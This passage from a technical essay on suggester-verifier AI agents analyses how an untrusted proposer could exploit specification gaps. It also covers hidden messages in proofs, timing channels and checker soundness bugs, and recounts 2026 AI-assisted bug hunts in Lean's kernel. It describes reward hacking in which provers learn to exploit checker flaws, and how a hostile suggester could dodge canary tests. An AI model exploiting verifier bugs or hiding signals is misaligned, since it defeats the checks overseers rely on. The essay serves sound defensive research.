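So far, the worst the suggester could do was waste an opportunity. But if EU omits something people care about, an accepted action can be worse than the fallback. Suppose EU counts the plants and the electricity bill but not the neighbor's well. A plan that saves the plants and pollutes the well could have a valid proof.

Stronger search makes the same gap in the specification more dangerous, because the suggester is more likely to find a plan that exploits it. Suppose one in every million provable plans pollutes the well. A hostile suggester that finds ten provable plans at random has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding one that does. If it finds ten million, about ten of them will pollute the well on average, and it can choose among those.

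A suggester that sincerely tries to maximize EU can also do damage. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a machine that optimizes only some of the things its owner values, in a world with limited resources. They prove that if the machine settles into a final state, everything its objective omits is at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the machine could reduce an omitted thing a little further and use the freed resources to improve something in its objective.

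One of their examples is a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and total utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose that no amount can fall below 0, that the system starts with high diversity and well-being, and that it changes the amounts in equal pairs:

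| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Value of the system's objective | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

A weak optimizer that stops at the second row helps everyone, but a stronger one that continues to the last row leaves the designer worse off than at the start. The loss is modest here because the omitted amounts can't fall below 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under fairly general conditions, total utility can end up arbitrarily low if the omitted amounts can fall far enough.

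The target theorem compares only the numbers in the third column, so if the first row is the fallback, all the other rows satisfy it. The verifier would therefore accept the last row, along with a valid proof that it is an improvement. A suggester that stops at the first proposal it can prove might do less harm here than one that keeps searching.

### Raising the bar

Designers could require proposals to do better than the fallback, not just match it. If the target theorem required an expected utility of at least 0.58, only three of the eleven greenhouse plans would pass, and the suggester's freedom would fall from 3.5 bits to 1.6. But the proofs would be harder to find. If the suggester could prove only that its best plan was worth at least 0.57, the agent would reject the plan and get the fallback's 0.50.

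In *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018) study a searcher that has interests of its own. The searcher examines n candidates drawn from a known distribution and proposes its favorite among those that meet a bar set by another person, who sees only this proposal. Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that some bar always secures, on average, at least half of what that person would get by examining the same candidates and taking the best.

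For example, suppose there are ten candidates, and each one's value to the person is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of the ten is worth 0.909 on average. One good bar is 0.933, which at least one candidate exceeds half the time. Even if the searcher always proposes the worst candidate that passes, the person gets at least 0.933 half the time and nothing otherwise. That averages at least 0.467, just over half of 0.909. If the searcher's preferences are unrelated to the person's, and both sets of values vary continuously, the guaranteed share of the best candidate's average value rises to about 63%.

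In this result, "nothing" means the status quo, so for our agent the result describes the gain over the fallback. Two of its assumptions are hard to meet. First, the designers have to know how many candidates the suggester can find and how the candidates' values are distributed, which is difficult if the suggester is much more capable than they are. Second, the suggester must never prefer rejection to acceptance. A hostile suggester might, and the higher the bar for acceptance, the easier it is to mistake its silence for a failure to find a good enough proposal.

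The strictest possible requirement is a proof that no available action is better than the proposed one. The suggester could then hold back only by returning nothing. However, the proof would have to cover actions that nobody has thought of, including every program the agent could install.

A higher bar can do harm if EU is incomplete. In the table about recommendations, the best state has a total utility of 20 but scores only 10 on the system's objective. A bar of 14 would exclude it and admit only states with a total utility of 16 or less. So it makes sense to complete the specification before raising the bar.

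### Tightening the specification

The direct way to fix an omission is to add the missing item to EU, but someone has to notice the omission first. Experience with verified software suggests that people and AI systems often overlook such gaps. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) had language models write programs with proofs from formal specifications, then inspected a sample of the successes. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from other languages. The models wrote trivial programs where the specifications allowed them.

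Vempaty and colleagues measured this with a system in which AI agents wrote both the specifications and the programs. On two sets of problems, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) failed tests that the agents had not seen. Some of these failures may have had other causes, such as faulty translation of the verified code into Rust. Passing the tests did not show that a specification was good either. On the second set, only 535 of the 1,316 verified programs that passed the tests also passed further checks, which included testing whether the specification accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones.

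What the author of a specification has seen also matters. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) describes tests in which models wrote specifications for faulty programs, and some of these specifications let the faulty program pass. Among those written by GPT-5.4-mini, 17 in one set and 21 in another described what the program did instead of what was required. Another 12 and 13 were merely too weak. This is a good reason to write EU before the suggester makes any proposals, and to keep the suggester out of writing it.

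Comparing a new specification with a trusted one is hard. According to *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), even the best models can rarely prove that two nontrivial specifications are equivalent.

Designers could instead try to protect whatever EU leaves out, by requiring a proof that an action leaves everything else as it would be under the fallback. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell see their results as support for limiting a machine's impact in this way. But the agent then loses good trades as well as bad ones. In the recommendation example, if diversity and well-being must both stay at 7, their squares use up 98 of the 100 units. Revenue and engagement then have to stay at 1 each, and the designer can't get from 16 to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can do better by changing the objective as the optimization proceeds, but they have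 to keep watching and recognize when something they value is declining.

### Fixing the answer in advance

Another approach is to accept only the answer that a rule picks out, which could be "the shortest proof", so that the suggester has no choice to make. The rule can't apply across all proposals, because the shortest proof would probably be the trivial one for the default action. The designers would have to fix the action first and then demand the shortest proof about it. The suggester could still influence which action is chosen, but not how the proof is written.

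Finding the shortest proof is also hard, and confirming that it is the shortest is harder. Gu and colleagues trained a model to shorten proofs, which cut one proof of a Putnam problem from 1,097 tokens (small units of code) to 76. On average, it cut proofs of Putnam problems from 1,468 tokens to 811, using 2,432 attempts per theorem according to *Lean Refactor* (2026). *Lean Refactor* itself uses about 30 calls to a larger model. Neither system shows that no shorter proof exists. Even with only 100 possible tokens, there are 10¹⁵⁰ strings of 75 tokens, too many to check one by one.

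In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Christiano proposed using incentives to get an untrusted AI to reveal an answer it had not "hand-picked". Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that separate copies of the AI might coordinate without communicating, and Christiano later added a note that the scheme does not work.

### Choosing at random

The agent could also choose at random among accepted proposals. With the eleven greenhouse plans, this averages 0.55, better than the 0.51 from a hostile suggester but worse than the 0.60 from a helpful one. Random choice does little good if the suggester controls the list, because it can then submit only the plans it prefers.

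The agent could avoid this by drawing a plan at random itself and asking the suggester to prove that plan. Of the 1,048,576 heating plans, 1,024 have a proof. Suppose one of those 1,024 pollutes the well. If the agent draws once, its chance of drawing the bad plan is less than one in a million, and the suggester can't raise that chance by refusing to prove other plans. But if the agent keeps drawing until it gets a proof, the suggester can withhold proofs until the bad plan comes up.

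Only 1 plan in 1,024 has a proof, so an agent limited to a single draw almost always takes its fallback. Most of the suggester's value lies in finding good actions that a random draw would miss, and this method loses nearly all of that value.

### Throwing the proof away

If the verifier deletes each proof after checking it, nobody can read a message hidden in the text. The suggester can still choose the action, so deletion helps most when the designers have fixed the action in advance and need only a yes or no. The suggester then controls only one bit, by supplying a proof or withholding it. The verifier should also report at a fixed time, because otherwise the suggester could convey information through how long it takes to respond.

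But people then can't learn from the proof or run it through a second checker. One compromise is to store the proof where only other checkers can read it.

### Is a floor enough?

One can reply that safety doesn't require most of these measures. If the fallback is "do nothing" and EU is right, even the worst suggester can't make the agent's expected results worse than doing nothing. The difference between 0.51 and 0.60 is a missed benefit, and designers who suspect they are missing benefits can try another suggester. Fallenstein and Soares take a similar position, relying on the suggester for benefits but not for safety.

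This reply is convincing as long as EU includes everything that matters. It even covers a suggester that tries to gain influence over later decisions, because a complete EU would count the harm from that influence. But the reply depends on the specification, and a powerful suggester is the most likely to find harmful proposals that the specification fails to rule out. The floor protects the plants in the greenhouse however hard the suggester searches, but it does not protect the neighbor's well. Designers who are unsure what they have left out therefore have a reason to limit the suggester's choice, even if they lose some good proposals.

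## How well do real checkers stand up to an AI that looks for flaws?

The agent is guaranteed to match its fallback policy only if the verifier accepts only valid proofs. Real checkers sometimes contain soundness bugs, which let them accept false theorems. Such a bug usually makes it possible to prove a contradiction, from which every other sentence follows. A suggester that found one in the greenhouse agent's verifier could get any action accepted, including turning off the heater on a freezing night. In 2026, several people used language models to search widely used checkers for soundness bugs and found quite a few.

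### The searches of 2026

In March, Tristan Stérin had Claude Opus 4.6 look for contradictions in the kernels of theorem provers. It found seven in Rocq (formerly Coq) and two in nanoda, an independent Lean checker written in Rust. It found none in Lean's official kernel. That month Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, argued that Lean's small core and several independent checkers were holding up.

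But a stronger searcher may find flaws that an earlier search missed. In July, Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug in Lean's official kernel with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's release notes, *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the bug, and such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug did not affect Comparator, which Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs that may be dishonest.

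The next bug involved a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which Ramana Kumar, who had earlier worked on Botworld and Candle, produced with AI assistance and published on July 25. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Lean's official kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda.

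The fault was in the kernel's support for nested inductive types, as de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. An inductive type is a data type defined by the ways to build its values. It is nested if it uses itself inside another type, such as a tree defined as a list of smaller trees. The kernel failed to check one part of such definitions. De Moura stresses that the rules of Lean's logic were sound and that the mistake was in the code.

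On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later and released it the same day.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped them search the kernel with an AI specialized in cybersecurity, which found more programming mistakes. Later in August, Selsam reported three more ways to prove a contradiction, found with OpenAI's internal models. All three require a deliberately constructed input. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* therefore says that they matter for proofs from an untrusted source, and not for people who only check their own work. They matter for a suggester-verifier agent because its suggester is an untrusted source.

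| Fault in Lean | Where it was | How other checkers did |
|---|---|---|
| Nested inductive types (the Collatz "disproof") | Kernel | An old version of nanoda accepted the proof because of a bug of its own, and Lean4Lean had the same bug as the kernel |
| Mistakes that Selsam had reported by August 1 | Kernel | nanoda caught all of them |
| Test for whether two expressions are equal | Kernel | nanoda caught both false proofs |
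| Test for whether an expression is a proposition | Kernel | nanoda accepted the false proof, but Lean4Lean probably lacks the bug |
| Counter used in managing memory | Runtime, the software that supports Lean programs as they run | Checkers that do not use Lean's runtime were unaffected |

### What agreement between checkers is worth

Lawrence Paulson, who created the prover Isabelle, took the Collatz case as evidence against relying on independent checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he said he knew of no case where one had caught a soundness error that a prover's own kernel had missed. He compared storing proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere and finding that it doesn't work either when your own car breaks down.

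Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the mistakes that Selsam had found by then. Selsam was looking for mistakes deliberately, so nanoda didn't save anyone from believing a false theorem in these cases. But the result answers part of Paulson's objection, because an attacker who knew only those mistakes could not have got a false proof past both checkers.

The Collatz disproof got past both Lean's official kernel and nanoda because it exploited two unrelated bugs. nanoda checked the part that the official kernel missed, but it failed to check something else. nanoda's developer had fixed that bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean's kernel. De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, since the attack needed a separate bug in each program, but that it works only for people who keep both up to date.

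How much a second checker helps depends on how often the two are vulnerable at the same time. Suppose each contains an exploitable bug 10% of the time. If the bugs occur independently, both checkers have one about 1% of the time, or less than four days a year. But if half of each checker's vulnerable time is due to bugs they share, both are vulnerable at least 5% of the time, or about 18 days a year. A third checker with the same shared bugs would not bring this below 5%.

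Checkers do share bugs. Lean4Lean had the Collatz bug because its code for inductive types is a port of the official kernel's. nanoda avoided that bug but shared another one in August. Even separate bugs may be found at about the same time. Kumar's disproof used a bug in nanoda that someone had just reported. He believes this was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen the report. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, suggests that models strong enough to find such bugs had recently become available. If so, each new generation of models may expose flaws in several checkers at once, and an attacker could exploit those flaws before the developers fix them.

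Agreement between checkers is also no evidence that they checked the right theorem. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) wrote a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. In his version, the primes 3 and 3 count as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards, although they add up to only 6. All six kernels accepted the proof, and they were right to do so because the misleading statement is true.

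### Faults outside what anyone had proved

In April 2026, an attack on lean-zip, the AI-written conversion of the zlib compression library, tested a verified program rather than a checker. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes how its author had Claude look for security flaws. The author first removed all the theorems and documentation, because Claude might have given up if it learned that the code was verified.

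Claude used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of unusual or damaged inputs to see whether it fails. In about 19 hours it ran the code almost 106 million times and found no memory faults in the verified part. It found two faults elsewhere:

- The part that unpacks archives trusted the sizes stated in a file. A crafted file could make it request far more memory than the computer had, which crashed the program. Nobody had proved anything about this part.
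- Lean's runtime could reserve too little memory for a block of data and then write past the end of it. This affected every version of Lean released up to then.

The author compares this with earlier tests of CompCert, a verified compiler for C, which found no bugs in its verified optimization passes but some in its unverified front end. In both cases, the proofs seem to have worked well where people had applied them. The archive fault is a gap in the specification, and proving more about the program could close it. The runtime fault is harder to deal with because every Lean program, including the official kernel, relies on the runtime.

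A fault in the runtime can also make a correct kernel accept an invalid proof. The memory counter fault that Selsam reported in August could allow a proof of a contradiction on a computer with enough free memory. Lean had been using an old version of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, and that version could give wrong results in rare cases. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)*, Lean now requires a newer version, and checkers that don't use GMP would catch errors caused by the old one.

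Sometimes the flaw affects only how the result is displayed. The security company Trail of Bits found a fault in Lean's text handling while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) includes a screenshot of Lean's check marks beside a nonsensical proof, although the kernel's soundness was not at issue. An agent's verifier should therefore take its answer directly from the checker, not from what the surrounding software displays.

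### Why training can find the same flaws

Stérin, Hulin and Selsam were looking for bugs and reported them. Training can also lead a model to the same bugs without anyone intending it.

A prover that learns by trial and error gets a reward whenever the checker accepts its proof. Suppose that on a set of very hard problems, the model finds a real proof once in 10,000 attempts and exploits a checker bug once in 1,000. About ten of every eleven rewards then go to false proofs, so training mostly teaches the model to exploit the bug. Its developers see only that the checker is accepting more proofs. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training reinforces whatever earned a reward.

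In a small-scale case in 2025, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a language model trained to write Lean proofs, exploited a flaw in the checking of its proofs. GasStationManager (2025) then began a discussion on a Lean forum, *A more robust RL pipeline?*. Jason Rute blamed the developers for putting too much trust in Lean's front end, the part that reads source files. He thought the model might have mistaken the bad step for a legitimate one.

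Rute doubted that this had to lead to an endless arms race. He argued that the part open to attack could be very small and heavily inspected, with a fast checker for training and a stricter one for final results. GasStationManager replied that some uses need a larger trusted base. For example, anyone who wants guarantees about a running program also has to trust a compiler.

The bugs of 2026 were in the kernel, the part that Rute had expected to be hardest to break. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026), a LessWrong post signed by Max and Thomas, raises the possibility that OpenAI's models found some of them by cheating in training. However, de Moura describes a deliberate search that found the first group, and according to the Lean Language Reference, adversarial testing with AI, also deliberate, found the later ones.

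### False theorems as alarms

GasStationManager proposed adding "canaries" to the training problems. A canary is a statement that the developers already know to be false, so if the checker accepts a proof of it, the checker must have a flaw. In a variant, the problems include both a statement and its negation, and the checker must have a flaw if it accepts the model's proofs of both. This works even for open problems, because nobody has to know which of the two is true.

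Suppose 1% of the training statements are canaries and the model uses a bug on 200 statements chosen at random. The chance that it avoids every canary is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the alarm has about an 87% chance of going off. In practice the choice won't be random, and a model that uses the bug whenever it can't find a real proof would hit a canary sooner, because canaries have no real proofs.

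However, Rute pointed out that a language model may not attempt an obviously false statement, so the canaries have to look plausible. GasStationManager worried that if developers throw away every version of the model that sets off an alarm, they may be left with one that has learned to avoid canaries and still uses the bug elsewhere. It seems safer to fix the checker and restart from a version from before the model found the bug.

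A suggester-verifier agent could use canaries too. Its designers could prove that turning off the heater on a freezing night is worse than the fallback, then ask the suggester to prove the opposite. If the verifier accepted the suggester's proof, the agent would switch to its fallback policy and wait for repairs. This would catch a suggester that had learned to cheat out of habit. A hostile suggester that recognized the test could return no proof and save the verifier's bug for a real decision, so passing the test is weak evidence that the verifier is sound.

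Developers can also test checkers with known bad proofs, which does not depend on what a suggester attempts. Lean's developers have added proofs based on the Collatz bug to the Kernel Arena. Such tests are good at catching an old bug if it returns or appears in another checker, but they can miss new bugs.

GasStationManager also suggested having a second language model read each proof without access to Lean. In a trial, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4 both spotted the bad step in a false proof by DeepSeek-Prover-V2. But they also rejected another DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proof, which Lean's checkers had accepted, because they had trouble following its steps. Such a model could help pick out suspicious proofs for closer study. Requiring its approval would make the agent fall back more often, and a hostile suggester could write proofs to fool the model.

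### Smaller kernels and verified ones

Paulson recommends putting less in the kernel. Set theory and the logic of HOL start from a few principles, from which people can construct inductive types and recursive functions without adding new rules. A mistake in that construction may make a definition fail, but it can't create a contradiction. Lean and Rocq instead build such features into their kernels, and several of their soundness bugs have been in that code. Paulson admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. He recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone who cares most about soundness, and calls Candle "the ultimate" choice.

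Doing without built-in features is a lot of work for a prover's developers, and moving Mathlib to a different logic would be an enormous job. Lean's developers have instead begun to verify kernels for Lean's existing logic. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so no programming mistake in the checker can make it accept a contradiction. Con-leche checks Mathlib in about 100 seconds with eight threads and executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

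This was a major advance for Lean, which in January did not even have a formalized proof that its logic was sound. But people who rely on con-leche still have to trust its compiler and runtime, and the proof assumes that the set theory used for the model is consistent. To guard against compiler and runtime bugs, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. Since con-ron uses a different compiler and runtime, the same bug is unlikely to affect both. Unlike con-leche's proof, Candle's covers the machine code.

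The official Lean kernel checked con-leche's proof, so a bug in that kernel might have let through an invalid proof. Harrison thought this unlikely for HOL Light, but there is more reason to worry when a language model wrote the proof, since training may have taught it to exploit such bugs. Rechecking the proof with a checker of a different design would help.

Rechecking is getting harder as proofs grow. One Lean project already has more than 50 million lines, and de Moura says people are proposing libraries of over a billion. He says the present way of running external checkers won't work at that size. If people then skip the second check, they lose its protection on the proofs that are hardest to inspect by other means.

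Evidence from 2026 gives mixed support to the idea of trusting only a small verifier. When researchers found a bug, they repaired the checker without having to understand the models that wrote the false proofs. But even a small verifier can have a bug, and one is enough to remove the guarantee. Lean's kernel passed a search by one strong model in March, but by the end of August other searches had found several bugs in it.

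### How long can a false proof survive?

Max and Thomas have bet $256 on whether people would notice a false proof quickly. Max wins if, within a year of their September 2026 post, an AI-generated proof passes Comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it on Lean's forum, and they take 48 hours or more to find that it is flawed. Either a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement counts as a flaw.

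Max and Thomas both expect more soundness bugs to turn up and AI systems to use them. Max thinks that models under pressure to produce accepted proofs will also find ways to hide the flaws from people. Thomas, who writes tools for Lean, thinks experts have too many ways to inspect a suspicious proof for the flaws to stay hidden. For example, they can export it as plain data and examine it without running any of the attacker's code. A trick that works on the kernel also tends to cause visible errors elsewhere. The Collatz disproof fits his view, since according to their post everyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could find the trick. He is more worried about a trick hidden in a hundred million lines.

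Experts can catch flaws only in the work they examine, and Xena pointed out in November that for many of the papers in OpenAI's October release, nobody had yet systematically done the tests needed to trust their Lean code.

An agent has less time than a mathematician to find out that a proof is wrong. A false theorem can stay on a website for two days without doing much harm, but the greenhouse agent acts the same night, on a proof that no person reads. Even the repair that took an hour in July came three days after Kumar published his disproof. The agent could hold an accepted proof for a few weeks if the decision can wait, as with replacing its own verifier, and then run it through the latest version of every checker available. Heater decisions can't wait, so for those it has to rely on the checkers it has that night.
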